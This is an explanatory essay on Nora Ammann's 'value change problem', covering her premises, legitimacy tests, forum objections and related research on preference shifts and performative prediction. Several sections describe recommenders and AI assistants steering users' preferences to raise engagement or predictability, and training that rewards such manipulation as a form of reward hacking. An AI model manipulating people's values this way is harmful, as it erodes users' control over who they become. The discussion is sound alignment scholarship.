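# Nora Ammann's value change problem: the argument, the research it calls for and the responses

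## What Ammann asks of alignment research, and whether the problem was neglected

AI alignment is the field of research on making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. For large language models, the standard method has been reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the first model to give answers that score well on those predictions. Researchers usually divide the remaining difficulties into a technical problem, how to make a system follow a given set of values, and a normative one, which values it should follow and whose. In both cases, it is easy to assume that the values already exist and only need to be identified and built into the system.

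Nora Ammann's "value change problem" starts from a doubt about that picture, because people's values change and AI systems will influence how they change. In 2023 Ammann led PIBBSS, which runs research fellowships in AI safety and is now called Principles of Intelligence. On 26 October of that year she posted *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, six linked essays, on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two connected discussion sites where much alignment research first appears. The essays condense a longer text she had written for academic philosophers. She also presented the argument in a workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, at NeurIPS 2023, a major machine-learning conference.

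Ammann's core claim is that alignment researchers have to keep AI systems both from changing people's values in illegitimate ways and from hindering legitimate changes. She argues from three premises: human values are malleable, meaning that they can change and could have developed differently; some changes of value are legitimate and some aren't; and AI systems can affect how people's values develop, and will get better at it.

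Ammann treats the last premise as fairly obvious: other people, markets and technologies already shape what we come to care about, and AI systems now sit in media, advertising, education and personal assistance. The premise about legitimacy does the moral work. Without a defensible line between acceptable and unacceptable change, the argument shrinks to the observation that AI influences people, as teachers and advertisers do. (Her provisional line, roughly, is how far the person directed the change.)

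From this she derives three tasks for the design of AI systems: to find out how such systems do or could change people's values, to work out when a change is legitimate, and to build systems that don't cause illegitimate change while permitting, or even enabling, the legitimate kind. Unusually, she also objects to systems that prevent legitimate change. On her view, an assistant that kept all its users exactly as they were when they signed up would harm them even though it manipulated nobody.

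Ammann also makes the point in terms of "direction of fit", which philosophers have long used to separate beliefs from values. Beliefs are supposed to change to fit the world, while values are what we try to make the world fit. This distinction no longer holds once values are malleable, because the world sometimes ought to change a person's values, and someone who never lets it do so gives up any chance of moral growth. An engineer who treats a user's current values as a fixed target has already taken a position on when the world should change them, probably without noticing.

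### Are values malleable?

In *Premise one*, Ammann (2023) describes several ways values change. One is *replacement*, as when Anna, who used to eat meat, changed her values about the moral standing of animals and became a vegetarian. Another is *development*, as when Bob comes to value compassion while still valuing courage. A third is *refinement*, as when Clara, who once took honesty to mean not knowingly saying false things, decided that it also rules out deceiving people without literally lying. Ammann doesn't insist that these categories are exclusive or complete, and the argument doesn't depend on it.

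A value change is genuine only if it shows in how the person reasons and behaves, and only if it could have gone another way. Clara might instead have come to care about whether people act honestly from virtue or only from duty, or have settled on a view about white lies. If her idea of honesty could have developed in only one direction, a critic could fairly say that a latent value had unfolded and that her values had not changed. Acting differently at gunpoint doesn't count either, because the person's underlying values stay the same.

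Ammann's test for malleability is whether a person's values could have been different "in the relevant sense", a phrase she admits in a footnote "sweeps a bunch of nuance under the rug". That nuance matters if, for example, Clara has a fixed rule inside her that turns experiences into values, so that different experiences would have given her different values. Her values pass Ammann's test, but someone who believes values are fixed could reply that the rule never changed, while agreeing with Ammann about everything Clara will ever do.

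Ammann's case that values are malleable begins with children. If values were fixed, a child would already hold all the values it will have as an adult, including a stance on marriage and on anarchism, and she finds this wild. One defence is that the child holds those values latently. Ammann replies that a child who thinks all violence is atrocious could become a pacifist, but could equally come to believe that only a strong state with a monopoly on force keeps violence down. If the outcome depends on what the child lives through, the early inclination underdetermines the later value, so values are malleable. If the outcome was settled all along and we can't see it, the theory of latent values predicts nothing we didn't already know. That is a good reason not to rely on the theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is false.

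If Ammann could keep only one argument, she would keep the argument from *open-endedness*. Human minds are bounded, so people keep meeting situations they have never considered and have no attitude towards. To function, they have to form an attitude, which changes their values. Her examples include contraception, which unsettled older attitudes to sex, marriage and the role of women, and artificial wombs, which may similarly unsettle ideas about parenthood.

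This argument proves a bit less than Ammann says. She holds that to explain such cases without value change, a person's model of the world would have had to contain every relevant item in advance. But a general value applies to cases that nobody listed, so somebody who cares about suffering can judge a new farming method the first time they hear of it. The argument does show that general values often don't settle new cases. "Respect parents" doesn't determine who the parent is when a machine carries the child. People have to extend the concept, and more than one extension is reasonable. Whatever or whoever helps them choose has therefore shaped what they now value, and this influence is what matters for the value change problem.

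She then borrows two accounts from philosophy. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns events, such as becoming a parent or nearly dying, that change people so deeply that they can't properly foresee who they will be afterwards. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) concerns people who set out to acquire a value. For example, someone who doesn't yet enjoy haute cuisine, but suspects it has some value, goes to the restaurants anyway. Callard calls this person's reasons "proleptic" because they rest on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". Ammann offers both as existence proofs, but only if the accounts hold up. Callard's matters more for what follows because it describes a person rationally steering a change in their own values, and if this is possible, value change isn't only a harm to guard against.

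### The objection from terminal values

Many people in alignment will object that these examples show changes only in *instrumental* values, the means to someone's ends, and not in *terminal* values, the things someone values for their own sake. Ammann raises this objection herself. If I want the yellow box because I think it has chocolates in it, I lose interest when I learn that it's empty, but I still love chocolate as much as before. Likewise, Garry, who has learned to love poetry, may just have found another route to pleasure, which he wanted all along. Anna may always have objected to cruelty and simply learned something about animals.

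The objection draws on expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice. In this theory, an agent ranks outcomes by a fixed utility function, and new information changes only its estimates of which outcomes its actions will lead to. Ammann notes that any change in the function itself then looks like drift or a failure of rationality.

Ammann doesn't object to calling values "fundamental" if that just means they change slowly, as hunger presumably does compared with a taste for jazz. She objects to the idea that some values never change. One can always explain a change in someone's values by postulating a fixed higher value. Perhaps they want chocolate because they want tasty food, and tasty food because they want pleasure, and if their desire for pleasure changes, another value can be placed above it. Because this scheme fits any possible observation, it explains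 none of them. Knowing that Garry seeks "pleasure", for example, doesn't help anyone predict whether he'll take to jazz. Drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, Ammann also worries that people who describe what they love only in such thin terms get worse at sharing it. Garry's friend Harriet is likely to get him reading poetry if she tells him what she finds marvellous in it, but not if she tells him it is an effective strategy for seeking pleasure.

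This argument works against an unspecified fixed value but is weaker against a specified one. The claim "Everything Garry does serves his own pleasure" has content, and Garry refutes it if he knowingly sits through years of poetry that makes him miserable because he thinks the poetry is true. Showing that people can always invent a higher value also doesn't show that no higher value exists.

A commenter under the last post in the sequence raised a version of the objection that the reply does not address. The commenter conceded that actual people aren't coherent enough to have immutable terminal values, because they drift, get confused and don't separate ends from means. The claim was about what we *should* want. The commenter argued that the values we endorse at the deepest level are by definition ones we don't want to lose. On this view, our ideas about how to organise society ought to change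 over time, but that only means our terminal values on the subject are "meta-values" about how the other values should change. The commenter concluded that if we work out those meta-values and align AI to them, the rest follows.

The commenter's account isn't meant to predict Garry's behaviour, so its inability to do so is no objection. But its meta-values include values about how other values ought to change, and a value of that kind is a standard of legitimate value change. The commenter has therefore renamed Ammann's second task and placed it inside the AI's target, where someone still has to do it. Until someone does, AI systems will be talking to people whose values drift, as the commenter grants, and who can't reliably tell an end from a means.

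The disagreement is about whether alignment research has to address value change first. If researchers can find out what people ultimately endorse and load it into an AI, then a well-aligned AI would not corrupt anyone's values, because people don't want that, and value change needs no research programme of its own. If finding out what people endorse means asking them over years, while the AI systems that ask also influence the answers, then researchers have to address value change first. Ammann's arguments about malleability suggest that our situation is closer to the second, but they don't rule out the first.

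### How neglected was it?

Ammann says that more work is needed and that the problem is an integral part of aligning advanced AI, but she never calls the research neglected. That word comes from "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety", an earlier post by Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong. Rohin Shah summarised the post at the time in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research.

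One of Dai's problems is that even an aligned AI, sincerely trying to help, could accidentally corrupt its users' values. It might invent more addictive games or social media, or produce moral arguments that are very persuasive but wrong. The other problem is that groups with their own AIs will deliberately try to push everyone else's values in a convenient direction. Such attacks are easy because the attacker can check whether the target has started behaving as desired, but they are hard to defend against because nobody knows how to tell manipulation from useful information. Ammann's question about legitimacy is this same difficulty, which Dai raised about five years earlier.

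Shah agreed that the problems were real and that the AI safety community neglected them, but he disagreed about remedies. He doubted that anyone could build AI that was safe without relying on humans to make philosophical progress. He saw no reason to single out value corruption among the bad things that competing AIs might do, and he hoped that training the human supervisors would address much of it. Other researchers who answered Dai mostly accepted the basic point too. One had seen many discussions of it under other headings. Another was glad for people to work on it but had a comparative advantage elsewhere. The problem was neglected in 2018 in the sense that few people worked on it, though many had thought of it.

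For the following years there are two large readings of the literature. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, took four well-known papers on RLHF and related training, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept 94 that dealt centrally with values. Two annotators scored each paper against a list of questions. The results, with the rate at which annotators agreed:

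| Finding | Share of papers | Annotator agreement on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Does not define or describe "values" | 79% | 75% |
| Treats values as static | 53% | 51% |

The bottom row bears most directly on Ammann, but it is the least reliable, and its 53% is not a meaningful measurement. Agreement was 51%, the lowest for any question in the study. Smart and colleagues also give a corrected score, twice the agreement rate minus one, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected if two people answered a yes-or-no question at random. This question scored 0.02. The "static" category also combined papers that held that values don't change with papers that left their change unexplained.

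The sturdier rows tell a more useful story. Most of these papers never say what a value is, and they use recorded preferences in its place. A dataset of preferences is a snapshot. A researcher who works from one needn't believe that values are fixed; the question just doesn't come up. (The sample does lean that way by construction, since every paper in it cites the RLHF tradition. Work on recommender systems and social influence would mostly fall outside.)

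*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) is a broader review, covering 172 papers. One person coded 85 of them in full, so there are no figures for agreement between coders. The search ended in November 2023, the month after Ammann posted, so the review covers the field almost as it stood when she wrote. Harm to human values was already among the prominent motives for alignment research. Researchers warned that nobody can foresee what a technology will do to a society's values, and the philosopher Shannon Vallor had written in 2015 about "moral deskilling", the possibility that long reliance on machines weakens people's own moral abilities.

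McKinlay and colleagues also found several papers on what they call value dynamism, the way values change, which can happen at different speeds. A care robot may need different priorities as it moves from a patient's room to a relative's. A social media user who wanted entertainment may decide to be more careful with their time. Over centuries, a society stops regarding duels as the proper answer to an insult. A system that tracks such changes needs what they call calibration, which means ways of detecting that it no longer matches people's values and correcting itself. They write, "Value calibration was neglected in the research we analysed".

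The 2026 review only partly confirms Ammann's case, because the neglect it documents is of a neighbouring and easier problem. That problem is calibration, which means keeping up with people's values as they change, whereas Ammann is worried about what changed them. A recommender system could gradually give its users a taste for outrage, then detect the new taste and serve it, and still be perfectly calibrated. Better calibration with no account of legitimacy could therefore make her problem worse, because the system would serve the very values it had instilled. On Ammann's problem, the review suggests that many authors cited the danger as a reason for their work, though the work itself was mainly about learning what people value.

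"Neglected" was a fair word for the legitimacy question in 2023, but it fits less well now. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) argues that alignment should stop treating values as static and build systems that reason about them over the long term. It notes that values shape behaviour and behaviour in turn shapes values. It is a position paper with a list of open challenges, and it mostly calls for adaptation, so it is closer to calibration than to Ammann's question. Other researchers have come nearer to her question, with formal models in which an AI's actions alter the standards by which people judge it, and in 2026 with an experiment and a study of real conversations.

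### The response to the sequence, and what Ammann did next

The posts drew little attention. On 1 June 2025 Ammann's author page on GreaterWrong, an alternative reader for LessWrong, showed 126 points of karma (the forum's net score of votes) and 16 comments for all six together. The post on legitimacy had seven of those comments and the introduction had none. The post on premise one had 21 points then and 26 by mid-October, with a single comment, which suggested polling people at various ages to settle whether their values change. This is a reasonable suggestion, since Ammann argues from examples and cites no surveys. By comparison, Dai's post had 110 points and 26 comments in February 2026 on LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* page. Karma measures attention at best, and posting six philosophical essays on one day may have reduced the attention each received.

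"Gradual Disempowerment", a later paper that Ammann wrote with Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, did much better, with 162 points on the same author page four months after its release in January 2025. According to the summary in *Human Empowerment in an AI Society*, it argues that humans could lose control of their civilisation even if no rogue superintelligence conquers them. The economy, the state and culture serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people taking part. As AI replaces that participation, they depend on people less and may drift away from human interests.

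This connects to the value change problem through culture. People pick up most of their values from the culture around them, so if culture drifts, their values are likely to drift too, even if no single system has manipulated anybody. This case is harder than the ones in the sequence, which can usually be traced to a particular recommender or assistant. Remedies are also scarce. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* welcomed the paper warmly, but its author knew of no good proposed solution.

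Ammann has since turned to different work. She is a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where she runs Safeguarded AI, according to her profile at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Safeguarded AI has about £60 million to develop mathematical tools that AI agents can use to produce software, chip designs and control systems with formal proofs of correctness. In January 2026 she appeared on a podcast episode, Future of Life Institute's *How to Avoid Two AI Catastrophes* (2026), which was advertised as covering rogue AI, runaway competition, secure code and AI-supported bargaining.

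## Deciding which value changes are legitimate

Ammann needs to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable value changes without relying on whether one likes the result. She calls a change "legitimate" based on how the person came to hold the value, not on whether the value is good. She borrows the term from political philosophy, where people can ask whether a government gained its power properly without first deciding whether its policies are good.

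Her reason is that a change in a person's values also changes the standard by which they would judge it. Micah Carroll, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, asked her on the Alignment Forum where she had explained this. She answered that the idea comes from Paul's and Callard's work on transformative experience and aspiration. Becoming a parent, for example, may be irrational by someone's earlier values and rational by their later ones, and it isn't clear which should count.

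Other people can still judge the values someone ends up with. If a man comes to enjoy cruelty, his neighbours can say that he has got worse, even if he changed freely. Ammann doesn't have to deny this, since she claims only that the process of change raises a moral question of its own. That question is also more workable for AI developers, who would otherwise have to rank the values of millions of users. But they can't settle it just by asking users afterwards whether they are happy with who they have become, because a persuasive enough system could get them to say yes.

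Ammann allows that legitimacy may come in degrees and that some changes may be neither legitimate nor illegitimate. Her argument requires only a real difference between clear cases of legitimate and illegitimate change.

### Three ways to come to love jazz

Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel doesn't care for it at first, but he has a friend who loves it, and he suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to concerts, and eventually comes to love the music. Elsa also starts out indifferent, but she comes to love jazz by joining a cult that venerates it and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs to make its members feel the same way. Ammann argues that because Daniel and Elsa end up with the same value, the value can't be what is wrong with Elsa's case.

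Ammann suggests that the two cases differ in how far each person determined the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel was aspiring, in Callard's sense, and could have given up at any point. Elsa may have gone to the first meetings freely, but after that the cult exploited her psychology and left her little control.

The third case is less clear. A recommender system shows Finley many videos about the joys of jazz. Finley had no attitude to jazz before, but within a few weeks is obsessed with it, going to concerts and reading books about it. Ammann gives several reasons to doubt that this change is legitimate. Finley had no inkling that jazz was worth pursuing and just received the videos. The algorithm probably serves to increase the company's income more than to broaden Finley's horizons. Such platforms can also encourage compulsive use, which makes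 it harder to step back and reconsider. But none of this is nearly as bad as what the cult did to Elsa, so Ammann concludes that the case has elements of both legitimate and illegitimate value change.

Part of the trouble is that her test has two components, and Finley does badly on one and perhaps well on the other. Finley didn't start the change but could probably have closed the app. Requiring people to start the change themselves would be odd, because they often come to love music that happened to be on the radio. This suggests that the ability to change course matters more. The company's motive is a separate consideration, since it isn't a fact about Finley's control. A friend acting only out of enthusiasm could have sent the same videos, and Finley would have been just as passive.

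Ammann is also stricter in *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, where she treats value changes as illegitimate when a platform produces them by steering its users, because the users took no meaningful part in them and the platform reduced their ability to correct course. Whether Finley's case fits that description depends on how the recommender works and how strongly it influences Finley. Anyone measuring such changes has to decide which ones count as distortion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, excludes cases where an AI helps users articulate values they already held.

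Ammann calls her account a starting point and says she wants to test it on parenting and education. Those will be hard cases because children, whose upbringing she used as evidence that values are malleable, don't choose that upbringing and can't stop it, yet parents who teach a child to be honest are surely doing nothing wrong. Perhaps a good upbringing is one that leaves the child able to revise its values later. The test would then consider the abilities a person ends up with as well as the control they had during the process.

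The same difficulty arises in a milder form with adults. One commenter pointed out that people take on the values of every new group they join, at first as a mask and then sincerely, because an ill-fitting mask doesn't hold up under scrutiny. The commenter thought this was fine, and it usually is, but hardly anyone directs the process or notices it as it happens.

### Is it a harm to block a legitimate change?

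Preventing an acceptable value change isn't necessarily wrong. Ammann recognises this gap in the argument and tries to close it by imagining a society that systematically or arbitrarily keeps people from pursuits that might change their values. Most of us would call such a society authoritarian. She explains what is wrong with it in terms of two kinds of freedom. One is the republican freedom that the philosopher Philip Pettit defends, which is freedom from arbitrary power. The other is self-determination, which for Charles Taylor means actually having shaped oneself and one's life.

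She then argues that people would endorse this freedom on reflection, and appeals to three philosophers:

- **Kant.** If I want to keep my own ability to change my values, I should want to protect yours. (Ammann's wording of the categorical imperative is close to the golden rule.)
- **Rawls.** If I had to design a society without knowing my place in it, I would protect everyone's ability to revise their values, since I might turn out to be anyone.
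- **Mill.** People have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should act on their best current understanding but keep a sphere of liberty in which they can change their minds.

The appeals to Kant and Rawls extend to everyone a freedom that the reader already wants, but they give no reason to want it. Someone who thinks their religion has the final truth, and who would gladly give up the ability to leave it, could consistently want everyone else to give up that ability too. Mill does give a reason to want the freedom, so the argument depends mostly on him.

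His argument is a little hard to reconcile with the rest of Ammann's account, because it assumes that earlier values were mistaken, and she has said that it is unclear on what basis one could judge a change of values good or bad. People whose values have changed will tend to approve of their new ones, so a long record of apparent progress is partly what we would expect even if their values had not improved. I think a weaker form of the argument survives, because someone who judges by their present values that they have been wrong several times before has reason to expect to be wrong again, and doesn't need a neutral standard to see that.

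The political argument also doesn't fully support the conclusion. The society in the example stops people from exploring, whereas an AI product that never suggests anything unfamiliar leaves them free to look elsewhere. The lack of unfamiliar suggestions could still be a serious loss, and it becomes more like obstruction as more of a person's choices go through the product. But showing that the makers of such products should help people explore, and not just avoid obstructing them, takes a further argument about what they owe their users. Ammann words her claim carefully, saying that prevention is a harm at least under certain circumstances.

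### Objections from the forum

A commenter under the post on legitimacy argued that a value change could be illegitimate by Ammann's test and still acceptable. The commenter suggested that some changes might be like crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. A person might endorse such a change now, and would still endorse it if they knew more and had thought longer, but nobody could halt it once it had begun.

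Ammann found this appealing and agreed that people can sometimes do better by committing to see something through. But she had doubts about relying on the approval of an idealised self, as the commenter did. There may be several such selves who disagree, and the idea is hard to apply because nobody knows what they would accept. She also admitted that her criterion has "limited ambition" and will sometimes forbid good changes. For example, it would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the button somehow worked through a process that was legitimate for each person.

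Ammann accepts this drawback because she fears much worse outcomes without the criterion. She doesn't describe them, but one example would be that anybody certain of their own values would be entitled to impose them on everyone else. That is a good reason to apply the criterion to the button, where one person decides for all the others, but a weaker reason to apply it to the bridge, where the traveller decides for themselves. She could count informed consent given before crossing as a form of self-determination, but she would then have to say how informed it must be. If Paul is right, the people facing the biggest changes can't know what they are agreeing to.

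Another commenter went through a series of possible rules and found a problem with each. The first was that nothing may physically interfere with the brain, since an iron bar through the skull changes someone's personality illegitimately and heroin does something similar. But that would also rule out antidepressants, and forbidding them would be cruel. The next was that people may take such drugs voluntarily. But a drug that helps most people might give one patient schizophrenia, and that change looks illegitimate even though the patient took the drug voluntarily. So perhaps people have to approve the predictable effects beforehand.

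The commenter's last case is a pill that pays $1 million and makes whoever takes it 1% more like a mass murderer. Taking one makes the next more tempting. A gentle person who sees the danger could sign a legal agreement limiting what their later self may do, but the later self would object to it. The commenter didn't know whether binding the later self this way was legitimate.

This case is harder for Ammann than the bridge. The person chooses every pill and can stop after each one, so the process appears to meet both parts of her test, yet the result would horrify the original person. The agreement would protect the original person by taking away the later one's freedom to change course. Her test depends on whether someone could stop *if they chose to*, but the change alters what they would choose. A year into the cult, Elsa may be free to leave but not want to. To handle such cases, the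 test would need to cover whether the person can still judge the change as it happens, which requires an account of good judgment that doesn't depend on the values in question.

The same commenter was drawn instead to tolerating a very wide range of values but none outside it, which would rule out the murder pill directly. Someone replied that the boundary is hard to set, that borderline changes could add up until values cross it, and that common sense about which values are acceptable has changed greatly over the centuries. A limit on acceptable values may still be a sensible backstop, but it can't replace a test of how values change, because Elsa's love of jazz would be well within any reasonable limit however she acquired it.

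A further objection came from a commenter who worried that selfish and powerful actors have already caused much of the value change in history. One example was power-hungry leaders whipping up jingoism. A subtler one was that people value career success more than the money or the enjoyment of the work can explain, a desire the commenter suspected employers of instilling. The respondent agreed, and added that nobody can escape their ideological surroundings and that the best one can hope for is processes that occasionally push against them.

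So no one starts choosing their own values free of other people's influence. An employee who freely resolves to become more ambitious may be carrying out a plan that somebody else instilled in them, and the change would still pass Ammann's test. A system that protects people's control over their values will therefore also protect the effects of earlier manipulation, though it can still be worth asking whether an AI system is adding a new distortion.

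### Comparing with a world without the AI

In a comment under *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Carroll, who had asked about the standard of judgment, suggested a criterion that engineers might be able to compute. They would work out how a person's preferences would have developed without the AI system's actions, and judge what the system does by those preferences. Carroll calls this development *natural preference shifts*. The idea comes from *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022).

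The paper represents a user's preferences as a list of numbers, *u*, and each item of content as another list, *x*. The item's value to the user is the product *u · x*, which is high when the item fits the user's preferences. For everything the user picks, the system then compares the item's score under the user's current preferences with its score under the preferences they would have had without the recommender. A large gap between the two scores is a warning sign. For example, if a platform has given someone a taste for outrage, an outrageous video will score high under their current preferences and low under the ones they would otherwise have had.

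Nobody can observe that other person. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would use someone who could access and take in all the content and who had full control over how their own preferences developed. In practice, they use a recommender that picks items at random, so the selection isn't optimized for any goal. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to estimate how preferences would develop under random recommendations.

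They tested the method on simulated users whose preferences drift towards whatever is convenient. One recommender used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to maximise long-term engagement. A second learned the same way, but also got credit for choices that suited the user's initial and natural preferences, with all three scores weighted equally. The table gives the average total for each, calculated with full knowledge of how the simulated users change:

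| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | Engagement only | Engagement plus the two other scores |
|---|---|---|
| The user's current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The user's natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary recommender scored very well when judged by the preferences it had induced in users, and badly when judged by the preferences they would have had without it. The modified recommender corrected most of that shortfall but lost about 30% of engagement. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company might disagree. They also designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, so their results demonstrate that the method can work but don't measure how often real platforms need it.

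In the comment, Carroll said that natural preference shifts could at least guarantee that a system's effect is "not arbitrarily bad". His own later work qualifies this. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he never acts on it. Left alone, he would go on wanting to be one. An AI judged by that ambition should therefore push him into poetry, but once he is a poet he hates it. The guarantee protects Derek as he would have been, and the Derek who actually exists could be as miserable as you like. (The 2022 recommender would do a little better here, since it gives some weight to current preferences.)

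It is also unclear what "without the AI" means. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, ask whether the right comparison is a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all, and add that people might become more polarised in any of these cases. "Natural" here means only that this particular system didn't cause the change. If Elsa's cult had no computers, her conversion would count as natural, and by this standard a system would be right to recommend jazz to her.

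Daniel's case shows the opposite problem. Suppose he asks an AI system to help him learn to love jazz, and without it he would have given up after the second concert. By Ammann's test, this is about as legitimate as a change can be. But the Daniel who gave up still finds jazz boring, so by his preferences the system did badly to recommend it, and so would a good teacher who did the same. Carroll accepts in the comment that the method may prevent beneficial changes because they wouldn't have happened without the AI.

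One could try to repair the criterion by asking people how they want to change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, had already separated permissible preference change from manipulation, and stressed that people have preferences about how their preferences change. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests that Facebook could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. This would let Daniel have his lessons. But it again requires a judgment about which wishes deserve respect, and it relies on a company to act on answers that may cost it money. Carroll and colleagues, who cite Ammann on legitimacy, also conclude that a model's formal structure may not be enough to identify the right standard.

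Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, abandon the comparison with a world without AI. They think influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and they object that if a standard always permits the AI to do nothing, it will often recommend doing so. They would instead limit both manipulation and the conflict a system may create among a person's wants, goals and values, and they would require that the person still endorse the course of events at the end.

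Daniel would pass all of this, with or without help from an AI. But Elsa might pass most of it, because a thorough cult leaves its members with few inner conflicts and she would say she is glad she joined. Only the bounds on manipulation would exclude her, and Kanwal and Tran can't set those bounds without knowing which ways of changing someone's mind are acceptable.

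## How an AI system could change people's values or stop them changing

Ammann proposes one mechanism by which AI systems could cause illegitimate value change and another by which they could block legitimate change, and both could operate even if nobody wanted the result.

### Predicting people and steering them

Her mechanism for illegitimate change starts from prediction. A forecast about people can affect what they do, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. Predictions that influence their own outcome are called performative, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give two everyday examples in *Performative Prediction*. A video platform prominently displays a video it expects a visitor to like, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers there, and they fill it. Performative predictions aren't always bad. For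 example, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that doctors predict illness partly to prevent it.

A firm whose predictions are performative can improve them by learning more about what people want, or by steering people towards wanting things that are easier to predict. Ammann imagines an AI assistant that narrows her tastes until she always asks for burger and fries. To use invented numbers, suppose she now wants that meal on 60% of evenings, and the assistant can't tell which ones. Its best guess is burger and fries every evening, which is wrong 40% of the time. If its suggestions lead her to want the meal on 95% of evenings, the same guess is wrong only 5% of the time, though the assistant has learned nothing new about her.

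Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write this as an identity in which a model's error after people react to it equals its error on today's data plus the change their reaction causes. In the example, 5 = 40 + (5 − 40). *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) calls the two strategies *ex-ante* and *ex-post* optimisation. Ex-ante optimisation fits a model to data the firm already has. Ex-post optimisation chooses the model that does best after release, for example by trying several versions on live users. A team that does this and keeps the most accurate version could therefore unknowingly select for steering.

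The team might never see the problem in its data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe "stable" models, which fit the data resulting from their own use as well as possible, and compare them to echo chambers. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence people, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. So a recommender's accuracy is no evidence that it has left its users' tastes unchanged.

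How far a firm can steer people depends on what Hardt and colleagues call its *performative power*. To calculate it, one takes something measurable about each user, such as the hours they spend watching radical videos. For every change the firm could make to its algorithm, one works out how far each user's hours would move, up or down, and averages over all users. Performative power is the largest average the firm could produce:

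*P* = sup over *f* of (1/*N*) Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*(*u*, *f*))]

Here *N* is the number of users, *z*(*u*) is the current data on user *u*, *z*(*u*, *f*) is what the data would be if the firm took action *f*, and E is the expected value. Hardt and colleagues designed the measure for competition regulators, who can use it without knowing a firm's aims or how its market works. They prove that a firm with little performative power gains little from steering. In their simple market model, monopoly and personalisation increase this power, competition reduces it, and two firms offering perfect substitutes can have none. This result is less reassuring for personal assistants, because an assistant someone has used for years has no perfect substitute.

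The measure covers behaviour, though, while Ammann is concerned with values. She grants in a footnote that some of the change may not be value change, but expects a non-trivial part of it to be. This is plausible for someone whose viewing has shifted over years, but less so for someone who clicked on a video because it was at the top of the page.

Ammann also argues that firms' steering will tend to make people's values simpler, more alike or more polarised, because firms profit from predictable customers. As evidence, she cites studies of "popularity bias", the tendency of recommenders to favour what is already popular, which narrows what people see. She expects AI assistants to have the same effect, because they have to guess what their users want and can guess better by making users' values simpler.

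### Carroll's objection and Ammann's reply

Carroll's comment proposing natural preference shifts, under *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, was mostly a critique of this mechanism. His first objection was that most recommenders pick the item a user is most likely to click on right now, without considering how predictable the user will be next month, and that clickbait may well make people less predictable. He added that a system that did plan ahead might also favor users with erratic tastes, as long as all those tastes were easy to satisfy.

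Carroll then distinguished accidental side effects from *incentivised* influence. Popularity bias is usually a side effect, just as television changed how people spent their evenings without any algorithm planning it. He thought most people worry more about systems that learn to change users because doing so raises the system's score. Reinforcement learning can produce such systems. If a recommender is rewarded in training for engagement over many months, it learns to exploit users' reactions, and changing what they like may be its best strategy. Performative power measures influence over a single step at a time, so Carroll didn't find it a natural fit for values that change gradually.

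Carroll also objected that performative power makes the problem look like one of greedy firms, and so a matter for policy. Even a wholly benevolent firm that trained an assistant to serve its users' long-term good would have to specify which changes to their values count as improvements, and nobody knows how to do that. If the specification is wrong, training may push people towards whichever values score highest under it. He regarded this as a form of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers intended.

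Ammann largely agreed. She conceded that present recommenders are short-sighted, and that the pressure towards predictability comes from performative prediction combined with the economic setting in which firms use it. But she added that whether influence is a side effect depends on where one draws the boundary of the system doing the optimising. A company that keeps adjusting a recommender for profit may in effect be planning to change people, even if the recommender itself is not. She suggested that a future economy run largely by AI could push people's values in a profitable direction without any single AI system trying to. She also found little comfort in the role of the economic setting, since it is extremely hard to keep AI models out of it.

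Her reply supports the claim that a profit-seeking firm would steer people, but not that it would steer them towards predictable behaviour, which needn't be the most profitable kind. Hardt and colleagues derive steering towards predictable behaviour by assuming that the firm's goal is accurate prediction, and they themselves mention that a platform could recommend addictive content. The burger-and-fries outcome is therefore one way for such an assistant to go wrong, and there is no general reason to expect it over the others. Carroll's point about the benevolent firm matters more for research priorities. If he is right, better regulation of platforms would remove one motive for illegitimate value change, but working out which changes are legitimate, the second of Ammann's three tasks, would be as hard as before.

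### Value collapse

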